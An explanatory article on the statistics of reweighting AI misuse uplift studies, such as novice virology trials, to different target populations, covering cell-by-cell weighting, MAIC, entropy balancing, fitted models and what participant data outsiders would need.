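# What participant data outsiders would need to reweight AI uplift studies

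## What is reweighting an uplift study, and why would an outsider want to do it?

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. Many of these studies concern misuse, so the task resembles part of what an attacker would have to do, such as growing a virus in a laboratory or breaking into a computer network. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to groups, called arms. One arm works with the AI, while the other usually has only the ordinary internet. The uplift is the difference between the two arms' success rates, or sometimes the ratio. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance is good evidence that the AI caused it.

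AI developers run these studies to judge how dangerous a model might be. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described an early one in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). Governments and independent groups run them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, an independent group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 153 volunteers spent eight weeks of summer 2025 attempting laboratory tasks that model building a virus from its genetic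 sequence.

None of these studies recruited attackers. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies and found that researchers fall back on students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real adversaries. Beyond that, who takes part depends largely on who is easy to reach and available. Active Site advertised at Boston-area universities, on social media and at community events, and needed people who were free four hours a day, five days a week. Four in five of its volunteers were undergraduates. The average uplift in such a trial describes the people who took part, so an analyst interested in a different group has to ask how far the result carries over.

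### How the average depends on who took part

Take an invented study of 400 volunteers. Half have laboratory training and half have none, and each half splits evenly between the two arms.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without AI | 1 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Successes with AI | 6 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Uplift | 5 points | 25 points |
| Share of the sample | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the target population | 20% | 80% |
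| Weight | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The study would report an average uplift of 15 percentage points, halfway between 5 and 25. If an analyst believes that 80% of the people likely to attempt an attack have laboratory training, the average for that population would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 21 points. The analyst uses the same participant results but gives more weight to those from people with laboratory training.

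Laboratory training here is a covariate, a characteristic the researchers recorded for each participant. It is also an effect modifier, because uplift differs between people with and without it. The target population is the group the analyst wants to know about, in this case real or modelled attackers. Reweighting means counting each participant according to a weight, which is the share of that kind of person in the target population divided by their share in the sample. Each trained volunteer therefore counts 1.6 times and each untrained one 0.4 times.

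Reweighting changes the result only if it adjusts for an effect modifier. If both groups had gained 15 points, every mix of them would give 15. No mix of the two groups in the table can give less than 5 or more than 25, so an analyst who suspects an uplift of 40 points among real attackers cannot produce that figure by reweighting this study. OpenAI's early experiment provides weak evidence that training can be an effect modifier. With AI, biology experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' rose by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

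The effect of reweighting depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The trained group in the table gains five times as many percentage points as the untrained group, but the untrained group has a much larger ratio, since its success rate rises sixfold and the trained group's rises by only half. Going from the sample to the target raises the difference from 15 points to 21 but lowers the ratio slightly, from 1.59 to 1.52, because trained people succeed so often without help. To get the ratio right, an analyst has to reweight the success rate in each arm and then divide. Averaging the two groups' ratios instead gives 2.4, which is wrong. An outsider therefore wants each group's success rate in each arm, because a published list of uplifts by group may not be enough.

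### The formula and its assumptions

Real studies record more than one covariate. A profile is one combination of their values, for example "has laboratory training and uses AI every day". The rule for any number of covariates is to take the uplift within each profile, multiply it by that profile's share of the target population, and add up the results:

Uplift in the target = Σ p(x) × [a(x) − c(x)]

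Here x is a profile, p(x) is its share of the target population, a(x) is the success rate among participants with that profile who had the AI, and c(x) is the success rate among those who did not. The sign Σ means "sum over all profiles". The formula does not include the sample's own mix of people, which affects only how precisely the study can estimate a(x) and c(x). The estimates will be imprecise for any profile with few participants.

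Medical statisticians developed this kind of calculation because patients who enter clinical trials also differ from patients at large. For example, *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (Josey, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2020) applies the results of a trial of blood pressure treatment in people with diabetes to a representative sample of American adults with the disease. That sample came from a national health survey, but no one has a survey of would-be bioterrorists. For uplift studies, p(x) has to come from past cases, intelligence or judgement, and careful people can disagree widely about it.

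The formula gives the right answer only if the sample matches the target population on every effect modifier that the study did not record. Every profile in the target population must also occur in the sample.

Both conditions can fail in practice. Active Site paid its volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. If a determined person gets more out of an AI than a paid one does, and the researchers have no measure of determination, the reweighted figure will be off by an amount that nobody can calculate from the data. The condition that every profile be present is easier to check, and it often clearly fails. Active Site turned away anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in cell culture, molecular cloning or a standard method of measuring DNA. Its data therefore include no experienced virologists to count more heavily, and reweighting cannot estimate how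 much AI would help them.

Which covariates an analyst needs also depends on the effect measure. Josey and colleagues explain that estimating a difference between arms in a new population requires adjusting only for effect modifiers, but estimating each arm's success rate requires adjusting for everything that predicts success. An analyst who wants a ratio will therefore usually need more data about the participants than one who wants a difference.

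### Whose uplift matters

Reweighting is more than a technical task because people disagree about the target population. The reception of novice studies in early 2026 shows how much that choice matters.

In February, Active Site reported that access to AI made no significant difference to how many of its volunteers finished the core tasks. According to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), some people took this as proof that laboratory work depends on know-how that text cannot convey, and others replied that the models of mid-2025 were too weak. A separate objection was that people who have never kept a cell culture alive may be the wrong people to study.

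Two past cases lend some support to that objection. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone with partial expertise can spot bad advice and may lack only one or two things they need. Such people would also be the first to benefit as models improve, so studying them should give earlier warning than studying beginners.

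The case for focusing on novices rests mostly on their numbers. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they had the means. A country of 300 million would then have about 300 such people, while its roughly 200,000 holders of biology doctorates would include, on average, 0.2. This calculation assumes that malice is equally common in both groups, and it doesn't account for who is more likely to succeed. The argument still has some merit, partly because some experts already know how to do the dangerous thing, so AI adds little to what they can achieve.

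In the invented study above, an analyst who goes by head count will set the trained share of attackers close to zero and get an uplift of about 5 points. One who goes by past attacks might set it close to 100% and get about 25 points. Both could accept every number in the study and still differ by a factor of five.

Hong and colleagues warn that their trial's results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk. One of them, writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, added that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, a novice who tries to do laboratory work with AI help, and that studies of expert teams would be much harder to run. Teams are also a problem for reweighting. Active Site's volunteers worked alone, and averaging individual results would not show how a cell of five people, one of them a biologist, would perform together.

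Reweighting also cannot remove differences between results that come from the task, because it changes only the mix of people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), another novice study from the same month, tested people on biology problems at a computer and found that access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Much of the contrast with Active Site's result probably comes from the difference between answering questions and handling cells.

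A developer that runs its own study has to choose a target population, and that choice does much to determine the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two levels of biological capability that trigger stronger precautions. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and it can reach the "Critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, also from OpenAI, names both novices and experts as a concern. But definitions of "novice" differ. OpenAI includes anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Active Site used the term for people with almost no hands-on lab experience, and 18% of its volunteers came from the humanities or other subjects outside science and engineering. An analyst who preferred OpenAI's definition might give that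 18% a weight near zero and count the biology students more.

Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards if uplift passed 20 points, a figure invented for this example. With the half-and-half sample in the table, it would report 15 points and would not have to add them. With a target population that is 80% trained, it would report 21 and would have to act. This is uncomfortable even if the company acted in good faith, because it chose the population, ran the study and has a commercial interest in the answer. An outsider who can reweight the results to a different target population can at least check whether the conclusion changes.

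### Three levels of disclosure

Whether an outsider can do that depends on what the researchers release, and the possibilities fall into three levels.

A baseline table gives the distribution of each covariate separately. Medical papers nearly always print one, usually as their first table. For the invented study, it would show that 200 participants had laboratory training and 200 did not. If the researchers had also asked about AI use, a separate line would give the number who used it daily. The paper would report the overall result elsewhere, as 81 successes with AI and 51 without, but would not show how many of those successes came from participants with laboratory training.

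A cross-tabulation makes that connection by giving the number of participants and the number of successes in each arm for every combination of covariate values. The success counts in the table above are a small cross-tabulation, with one covariate and four cells. But five yes-or-no covariates make 32 profiles and, with two arms, 64 cells. A trial the size of Active Site's would then have an average of between two and three people per cell.

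Individual records are a data set with one row per participant, giving that person's covariates, arm and outcomes. They keep details that a table of counts loses, such as exact scores, or which of several tasks the same person completed. Researchers may also hold richer material on each participant, such as chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez and colleagues, outside analysts from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, went through Active Site's transcripts and notebooks to find out why the AI had not helped more. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI arm as requesting the right materials for a DNA assembly task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a combination of fragments and a method that could have worked.

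## What can be calculated from summary tables, and what needs individual records?

Two invented studies show how much the form of published results matters. Each study has 80 people with AI and 80 without. The researchers recorded two covariates, biology training and skill at using AI, and each of the four combinations has 20 people per arm. Without AI, 4 of the 20 people in each combination succeed. The studies differ only in who succeeds with AI.

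| | Neither | AI skill only | Training only | Both | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in each arm | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Successes without AI, both studies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Successes with AI, study A | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Successes with AI, study B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Uplift in study A (points) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Uplift in study B (points) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
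| Share of the target population | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 100% |

The two studies would publish the same baseline table, in which half of each arm has biology training and half has AI skill. Both would report an average uplift of 20 points. Their subgroup results would also match if the researchers split the sample by one covariate at a time. Uplift would be 30 points among people with training and 10 among people without it, and the figures for AI skill would be the same.

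Suppose an analyst thinks 70% of likely attackers have both training and AI skill, and the other three combinations make up 10% each. In study A the uplift for that population is 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.7 × 40 = 32 points. In study B it is 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 60 = 44 points. A reader with only the baseline table, the average and the subgroup results could not tell which figure was right.

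### How far each table narrows the answer

An outsider with incomplete tables can still work out which answers are consistent with them. Suppose the outsider has the baseline table and the average uplift, and also knows that every cell has 20 people (which a baseline table wouldn't show). The 32 successes with AI and the 16 without could fall in any of the cells. If everyone with both characteristics succeeded with AI and none of them succeeded without it, uplift in the target population would be 68 points. If instead nobody with both characteristics succeeded with AI, and they accounted for all 16 successes without it, uplift would be minus 40 points. The usual published summary is therefore not enough to tell whether AI helps the people the analyst is worried about.

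Adding the subgroup results for one covariate at a time narrows the range to between 8 and 68 points, so the estimate must be positive. The ends of the range require strange patterns of success, so most analysts would make an assumption to get a single figure. The obvious assumption is that the benefits of training and AI skill add up. Each is then worth 20 points of uplift, so a person with neither gains nothing and a person with both gains 40. The analyst would get 32 points for both studies, which is correct for study A but 12 points too low for study B, and could not detect the error from the subgroup tables.

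The cross-tabulation, which in this example is the table above, removes the ambiguity, because it contains everything that the formula for reweighting needs.

### When a cross-tabulation is as good as the records

For a yes-or-no outcome and a fixed set of categories, individual records would add nothing to the cross-tabulation. An analyst could use the table to write out a file with one row for each of the 160 participants and columns for training, AI skill, arm and outcome. Apart from row order, this file would be identical to those four columns of the researchers' own data, so any calculation that uses only those columns would give the same answer from either file.

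This holds for the uncertainty of the estimate as well. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants, is

Standard error = √ Σ p(x)² × [a(x)(1 − a(x)) / n₁(x) + c(x)(1 − c(x)) / n₀(x)]

As before, p(x) is a profile's share of the target population, and a(x) and c(x) are its success rates with and without AI. n₁(x) and n₀(x) are the numbers of people with that profile in the two arms. In study A, people with both characteristics contribute 0.7² × (0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 20) = 0.0098 to the sum. The other three profiles together contribute 0.0006. The square root of the total is about 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

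The 95% confidence interval for study A's reweighted uplift therefore runs from about 12 to 52 points. The reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, compared with about 7 for the study's own average, because a quarter of the participants now carry 70% of the weight. The 12-point gap between the two studies is only slightly larger than that standard error. An outsider with a complete cross-tabulation can calculate the reweighted estimate exactly, but in a study of 160 people it may be too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

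This standard error treats the target population's shares as exact. Josey and colleagues warn that this understates the uncertainty when the shares come from a sample. An outsider who chose the shares by judgement has no sampling error to add, but repeating the calculation for several plausible targets would show how much the result depends on that choice.

If the outcome is a score rather than success or failure, each cell also has to include the average score and its standard deviation. With those, an analyst can again calculate the same reweighted average and standard error as someone with the individual records.

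Statisticians call this cell-by-cell method direct post-stratification. Remiro-Azócar, Heath and Baio (2022) note in *Marginalization of Regression-Adjusted Treatment Effects in Indirect Comparisons with Limited Patient-Level Data* that it fails when any covariate is continuous, such as age, or when there are several covariates to adjust for.

### What only individual records allow

Outsiders working from a cross-tabulation are limited to the categories the researchers chose. Suppose the researchers counted anyone who had taken a university biology course as trained, but an outsider thinks training should mean a year of laboratory work. The "trained" cells mix people who have that experience with people who don't, and no calculation can separate them. With records of each person's months of laboratory work, the outsider could choose any cutoff.

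Individual records also let outsiders analyse experience without a cut-off, by estimating how uplift changes with each extra month. A yes-or-no category treats someone with one month of experience and someone with five years as the same if both fall on the same side of the cut-off. Remiro-Azócar, Heath and Baio (2021) point out in *Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data* that turning a continuous covariate into categories can make an effect modifier look weaker than it is. An outsider working from a table may then wrongly conclude that a characteristic doesn't affect uplift.

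Missing data are another reason to want individual records. Suppose that among the 20 people with both characteristics in study A's AI arm, 12 succeeded, 3 failed and 5 dropped out. The table above would count the dropouts as failures, for a success rate of 60%. Leaving them out gives 12 of 15, or 80%. If nobody else dropped out, doing so would raise the uplift in the target population from 32 points to 46, a change larger than the difference between studies A and B. A separate column for dropouts would show how many there were, but only individual records would let an analyst see how far each person got and what they were like, and make a reasonable guess at how they would have finished. Records would also help an analyst estimate the missing answers of participants who skipped a question about their background.

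Some questions also depend on how the same person did at several tasks. If 12 of 20 people complete one task and 12 of 20 complete a second, the number who completed both could be anything from 4 to 12. The success rate for an attacker working alone who must complete both tasks is then between 20% and 60%, and separate tables for the two tasks can't narrow that range. Researchers could publish a joint table for the pair, but the number of possible combinations of results doubles with each further task, and Active Site's volunteers attempted several.

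Finally, individual records let an outsider look for effect modifiers that the researchers left out of their tables. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues recommend fitting a regression model, a formula that predicts the outcome from the covariates, with an interaction term that measures how much the treatment's effect changes with a covariate. Multiplying this term by the difference between the covariate's average in the sample and in the target population roughly estimates how far that covariate would shift the result. They add that single trials usually have too few participants to detect interactions reliably, so the search can suggest effect modifiers but shouldn't be used to rule them out.

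### Weighting people to match a set of averages

Weighting by cells is impractical with many covariates or continuous ones. Medical statisticians have an alternative that works from averages. They developed it for drug companies that want to compare their product with a competitor's when no trial has tested the two against each other. The company has individual records from its own trial but only the published article for the competitor's. *Methods for population-adjusted indirect comparisons in submission to NICE* (Phillippo, Ades and colleagues, 2016) is guidance on these comparisons written for NICE, the body that advises on which treatments the public should pay for in England and Wales.

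The most common method is matching-adjusted indirect comparison, or MAIC. It gives each participant in the company's own trial a weight, so that their average characteristics match those in the competitor's baseline table. It has four steps:

1. Choose the effect modifiers and find the average of each in the target population, such as a mean age of 52 or a share of 80% with some condition.
2. Subtract the target's average from each participant's value, so that zero means "the same as the target's average".
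3. Give each participant i the weight wᵢ = exp(α₁xᵢ₁ + … + αₖxᵢₖ) / Σⱼ exp(α₁xⱼ₁ + … + αₖxⱼₖ), where xᵢ₁ to xᵢₖ are that person's values from step 2. Choose the numbers α₁ to αₖ that make the sum under the line as small as possible.
4. Calculate the weighted success rate in each arm and subtract one from the other.

The third step matches the covariate averages to the target's. At the sum's minimum, its slope with respect to each α is zero. The slope for the first covariate is Σᵢ xᵢ₁ exp(α₁xᵢ₁ + … + αₖxᵢₖ), which is the weighted total of the participants' values from step 2. When that total is zero, the covariate's weighted average equals the target's average. Every weight is positive because it is an exponential.

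Entropy balancing is another way to find weights that match the target's averages. Many sets of weights do this, and entropy balancing chooses the set closest to equal, because uneven weights make an estimate less precise. It measures closeness by Σ wᵢ log wᵢ, which is lowest when all the weights are the same. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2020) proved in *Equivalence of entropy balancing and the method of moments* that this method and MAIC produce identical weights, although statisticians had for some years treated entropy balancing as an improvement. The weights are identical because entropy balancing minimises the logarithm of the sum in step 3, minus a constant, and a sum and its logarithm are smallest at the same point.

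*On matching-adjusted indirect comparison and calibration estimation* (Wang, 2021) shows that the method is a special case of calibration, a much older method that survey researchers use to make a sample match known facts about a population. Other versions of calibration measure the distance from equal weights differently. One uses squared differences, which loses less precision but can give some people negative weights.

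Matching on averages can miss how often characteristics occur together, as the four-cell example shows. In the target population, 80% of people have biology training and 80% have AI skill. Matching the sample to those two averages weights people with neither, one or both characteristics in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16. In the weighted sample, 64% of people have both, compared with 70% in the target population. The estimated uplift is 32 points in study A, which is correct, and 39.2 points in study B, which is 4.8 points too low.

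Wang derives a formula in which the bias equals the imbalance that the weights leave in a characteristic, multiplied by how much that characteristic changes the uplift. Here the weights leave the share with both characteristics 6 percentage points too low. In study A, having both adds nothing beyond the separate effects of training and AI skill, so the imbalance causes no bias. In study B it adds 80 points, so the estimate is 4.8 points too low (6% of 80). The analyst can remove this bias by treating "has both" as a third characteristic and matching its average too. The weights then become 0.4 for each of the first three groups and 2.8 for people with both, the same as dividing target shares by sample shares in each cell.

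### Why these methods don't help an outsider who has only tables

Published tables from a trial are not enough to reweight it with MAIC. The method was designed for analysts who lack full data on the target population but have complete records for the trial they want to reweight. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information* (Chen, Chen and Yu, 2022) also uses individual data from the study and averages from the target. Its method makes further use of the individual data by balancing the two arms on covariates for which the target has no figures, which makes the estimate more precise.

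An outsider to an uplift study has the reverse problem. They define the target population by what they think attackers are like, so they can describe it in as much detail as they want, including the share of people with every combination of characteristics. But they lack the trial data. Step 3 needs each participant's covariates and step 4 needs each participant's outcome, and a baseline table provides neither. A cross-tabulation would be enough, because an analyst can rebuild the relevant columns from it.

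The developer or research group that ran the study is in the same position as the drug company. It could carry out all four steps for any target that an outsider proposed, which is one reason to consider letting outsiders request calculations without receiving the data.

Full records also give analysts a wider choice of target population. In a MAIC, the company has to use the population of the competitor's trial as its target, even if a different population is of more interest. Cheng, Ayyagari and Signorovitch (2019), in *The Statistical Performance of Matching-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons*, argue that sharing individual records is preferable wherever possible, partly because analysts with records from both trials could estimate effects in other populations. This view comes from within the field that developed the method, as Signorovitch was the lead author of the 2010 paper that introduced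 MAIC.

### How well weighting works in simulations

Most of the evidence on bias and precision comes from simulations, in which researchers choose a true answer, generate artificial trials from it, and compare each method's estimates with it. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2021) simulated 162 situations modelled on cancer drug trials, with 1,000 data sets for each. They varied the size of the trial, the strength of the effect modifiers and how much the trial's participants resembled the target population. They counted a bias as troublesome if it was more than half as large as the random variation in the estimates. Comparisons that didn't adjust for differences between populations had troublesome bias in 147 of the 162 situations, while MAIC had it in none.

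Reweighting made the estimates less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², which is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give an estimate of the same precision. In the four-cell example, reweighting reduces the effective sample size from 160 to 77. The average reduction in the simulations was 19% where the trial and target populations were similar, 53% where they differed moderately and 79% where they had little in common. In real applications to NICE that reported the figure, the median reduction was 58%. A 58% reduction would leave Active Site's 153 volunteers with an effective sample size of about 64.

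When samples are small, the usual formula for the standard error gives figures that are too low. In trials of 150 people who bore little resemblance to the target population, 95% confidence intervals sometimes contained the true answer less than 90% of the time. An outsider who reweighted a typical uplift study towards a very different population could therefore be overconfident in the result.

The outcome in those simulations was survival time, whereas most uplift studies count successes. Cheng and colleagues simulated yes-or-no outcomes and also found negligible bias. With the better formulas for the standard error, confidence intervals were about as reliable as they should be when each arm had at least 50 people, but unreliable at 25 per arm, especially where the effective sample size was no larger than the number of covariates. In those cases, 95% confidence intervals contained the true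 value between 68% and 88% of the time.

Instead of weighting, an analyst with individual records can fit a model that predicts success from the covariates and the arm, use it to predict the outcome for every profile in the target population, and average the predictions. In 2022 simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues found this approach more precise than weighting with MAIC, and its advantage was largest when the trial and target had little in common. MAIC produced no estimate in 4 of the 18,000 simulated trials because no set of weights could match the target.

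The predictions were so good partly because the researchers gave the model the correct form. Josey and colleagues tested what happens when the form is wrong. In a scenario where the true effect was 8.9, the outcome model was off by about 1.4 on average, while the two versions of entropy balancing they tried were off by less than 0.3.

Statisticians disagree about which of those versions to use. The standard one calculates weights for everyone together. The alternative weights each arm separately to match the target, and in a simulated trial of 200 people this reduced the average squared error from 1.18 to 0.18. But when the trial differed greatly from the target, the alternative found a solution only about half the time. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues advise against it because randomisation makes the arms similar on every characteristic, including those nobody recorded, and they worry that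 separate weights could undo this.

All these results are probably too favourable to apply directly to uplift studies, because in most of the simulations the analyst knew every effect modifier and had data on it. When Josey and colleagues hid one modifier, all six methods they tested were off by about 0.2 or more, although the true effect was only −0.1, and larger samples did not help. Phillippo and colleagues also cite simulations in which MAIC produced more bias than no adjustment. Still, the findings support reweighting where the study recorded the right covariates, has at least 50 people in each arm and includes a fair number who resemble the target population. If the study recruited hardly anyone who resembles that population, disclosing all its data won't help.

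### Publishing a fitted model

Researchers who do not want to release records, or a cross-tabulation with very small cells, could publish a regression model that they have fitted to the records. For the four-cell studies, the part of the model that describes uplift would be

Uplift = g₀ + g₁ × training + g₂ × AI skill + g₃ × training × AI skill

where each covariate is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The numbers g₀ to g₃ are the model's coefficients. In study A they are 0, 20, 20 and 0. In study B they are 20, −20, −20 and 80.

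To reweight the result, an outsider replaces each term with its average in the target population: 0.8 for training, 0.8 for AI skill and 0.7 for both together. Study A gives 0 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 32 points. Study B gives 20 − 0.8 × 20 − 0.8 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 44 points. Both results match the cross-tabulation, and the outsider needed only four numbers from each study.

To calculate the standard error of the reweighted estimate, an outsider also needs the covariance matrix, a table that records how the errors in each pair of coefficients are related. The standard errors normally printed beside each coefficient are not enough, because they don't show these relationships. If chance makes g₀ too high in study A, for instance, it will tend to make g₁ and g₂ too low, and the errors partly cancel when the outsider adds everything up. With the covariance matrix, the outsider gets the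 correct standard error of 10 points for study A. If the outsider had only the separate standard errors and treated the errors as unrelated, the result would be 32 points, and the outsider might conclude that the study showed nothing. There is rarely a reason to print the covariance matrix in a paper, but it has only ten distinct numbers for a model with four coefficients.

A model can also handle more covariates than a cross-tabulation. Ten yes-or-no covariates would split a cross-tabulation into 1,024 profiles, but a model in which each covariate has one effect on success and one on uplift would need only 22 coefficients. The model could include continuous covariates such as months of laboratory work.

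Models of yes-or-no outcomes usually predict the logarithm of the odds of success, so an outsider can't just put the target population's averages into the formula. Suppose half the target population has a 50% chance of success and the other half has a 90% chance. The true average is 70%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 75%. The outsider has to predict success with and without AI for each profile, then average the predictions. To make this possible, the researchers have to publish the whole model, including the coefficients that describe success without AI. In medicine, analysts who use this method have to guess how characteristics combine in the target population, because published articles give only the average of each characteristic. An outsider who has chosen their own target can state the combinations.

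The main disadvantage of a published model is that the researchers have already decided which covariates to include, how to divide them into categories, what counts as success, how to handle people who dropped out and which interactions to allow. If they left out g₃, the best-fitting coefficients for both studies would be 0, 20 and 20. The published model for study B would look normal, and an outsider would calculate an uplift of 32 points for each study.

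Researchers could easily make that mistake in good faith, because many analysts keep an interaction in a model only if it is statistically significant. In studies of this size the standard error of g₃ is more than 25 points, so even a true interaction of 40 points would often not be significant. It would be safer to choose the interactions before seeing the results and publish them all, significant or not.

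An outsider can't check a model's fit from its coefficients. The most direct check would compare the number of successes the model predicts in each cell with the number that occurred, but this requires the cross-tabulation that the researchers may have been trying not to publish. The researchers could instead publish the comparison for larger groups, or have someone independent confirm the fit.

The researchers would also need to state which kinds of people the model covers, because a formula, unlike weighting, gives a number for anyone. A model fitted to Active Site's data would return an uplift even for someone with ten years of laboratory experience, and that figure would depend entirely on assuming that the pattern among beginners continues among experts.

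## Which facts about participants matter for reweighting?

No study can record everything about its volunteers, and each extra covariate has a cost. A yes-or-no covariate doubles the number of cells in a cross-tabulation, and matching the target population on more characteristics usually shrinks the effective sample. Researchers and outside analysts therefore have to choose. A covariate is worth including if it meets three conditions:

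- It plausibly changes the uplift.
- Its distribution differs between volunteers and attackers.
- An analyst can estimate its distribution among attackers, at least roughly.

*Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019), which applies its method to a development programme in Uganda, gives a formal basis for looking at both uplift and sample differences. It defines a "separating set" as any set of covariates W for which

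Y(1) − Y(0) ⊥ S | W

Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes the same person would have with and without the treatment, so their difference is that person's uplift. S records whether the person is in the study. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The formula means that among people with the same values of W, being in the study is unrelated to how much the AI helps. This holds if W contains all the traits that change uplift, or all the traits that decide who ends up in the study. An analyst can usually ignore a trait that changes uplift but is equally common among volunteers and attackers, or one that differs between them but doesn't affect uplift.

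Weighting on an irrelevant trait makes the estimate less precise. Suppose an analyst believes that 90% of attackers are men. Of the 148 Active Site volunteers who stated their sex, 65 were male. Weighting these volunteers to match the 90% target would cut the effective sample size to about 80. If sex has no bearing on uplift, the analyst would lose nearly half the sample's precision without correcting any bias.

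An analyst who can only guess how common a trait is among attackers can reweight the results using several estimates, but can't tell from the study which one is right.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes an appendix based on interviews with people who have run uplift studies. Several interviewees recommended recording participants' education, previous chemical or biological background, AI experience, and cognitive or behavioural features, with the last measured by tests or questionnaires. The appendix also advises researchers to report age and define terms such as "novice". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and urges researchers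 to record as many individual-level demographics as ethics review allows. These recommendations are sensible for data collection, but they don't identify which traits matter most for reweighting.

### Who gained most in the Active Site trial?

Hong and colleagues tested whether several participant traits changed the effect of AI. Too few people completed the later tasks, so the analysis used only the cell-culture task, in which 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the internet arm succeeded.

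The researchers measured the effect of AI with an odds ratio, which is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. For this task, the odds ratio was about 1.78. The researchers then estimated a ratio of odds ratios, the factor by which the odds ratio changes when a trait rises by one standard deviation. A value of 1 means the trait makes no difference to the odds ratio. A value below 1 means AI was less helpful to people with more of the trait.

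| Trait | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 |
| Prior AI experience | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 |

All three intervals include 1, and Hong and colleagues report finding no subgroups with substantially different effects. But the intervals are far too wide to show that AI helped everyone about equally.

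The paper also gives each trait's association with success in each arm, so the implied uplift can be calculated in percentage points. Uplift would be about 26 points for someone one standard deviation below the average in prior AI experience, and about 1 point for someone one standard deviation above it. For biology experience, the figures are about 22 and 5 points. If these estimates were right, both traits would matter a great deal for reweighting. But they may be noise, and the interval for biology experience also allows for the opposite pattern, in which more experienced people gain more.

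The width of an interval also shows how large an effect had to be for the researchers to detect it reliably. For prior AI experience, they had an 80% chance of a statistically significant result only if each additional standard deviation of experience cut the odds ratio by almost two-thirds or nearly tripled it. They could easily have missed a smaller effect.

Tests of this kind need very large samples. If researchers split a sample in half and compare the uplift in the two halves, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall uplift, because each half has fewer people and the comparison combines the errors of both. Detecting a difference as large as the average uplift therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting the average. Active Site's sample was too small to detect even the average uplift in this task, where the confidence interval ran from −2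 to 28 points.

The volunteers were also too similar for their results to show much about attackers with more experience. On a biology scale from 0 to 30, the average score was only 4.4 in the internet arm and 5.0 in the AI arm, and about half of those points came from questions on pipetting. Even a precise finding of no difference would have shown only that small variations among beginners don't matter. Before random assignment, everyone also took a four-hour course in using AI, which may have narrowed differences in AI skill.

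### Why traits that only predict success matter too

A trait can leave the odds ratio unchanged and still change the uplift in percentage points. The table below applies the same odds ratio, 1.78, to people with different chances of success.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6% | 3.6 | 1.71 |
| 20% | 30.8% | 10.8 | 1.54 |
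| 55% | 68.5% | 13.5 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 94.1% | 4.1 | 1.05 |

Uplift in percentage points is greatest for people with a middling chance of success. People with a very low chance rarely succeed even with AI, and people with a very high chance have little room to improve. Anything that predicts success therefore tends to predict uplift in percentage points, even if the AI has the same effect on everyone's odds.

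Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, that a trait may influence one measure of effect but not another. The covariates an analyst needs therefore depend on the measure, and on whether the analyst carries over to the new population the success rate in each arm or the effect itself. Carrying over a difference requires only the covariates that modify it, but with yes-or-no outcomes this may not shorten the list much, because most predictors of success will also modify the difference.

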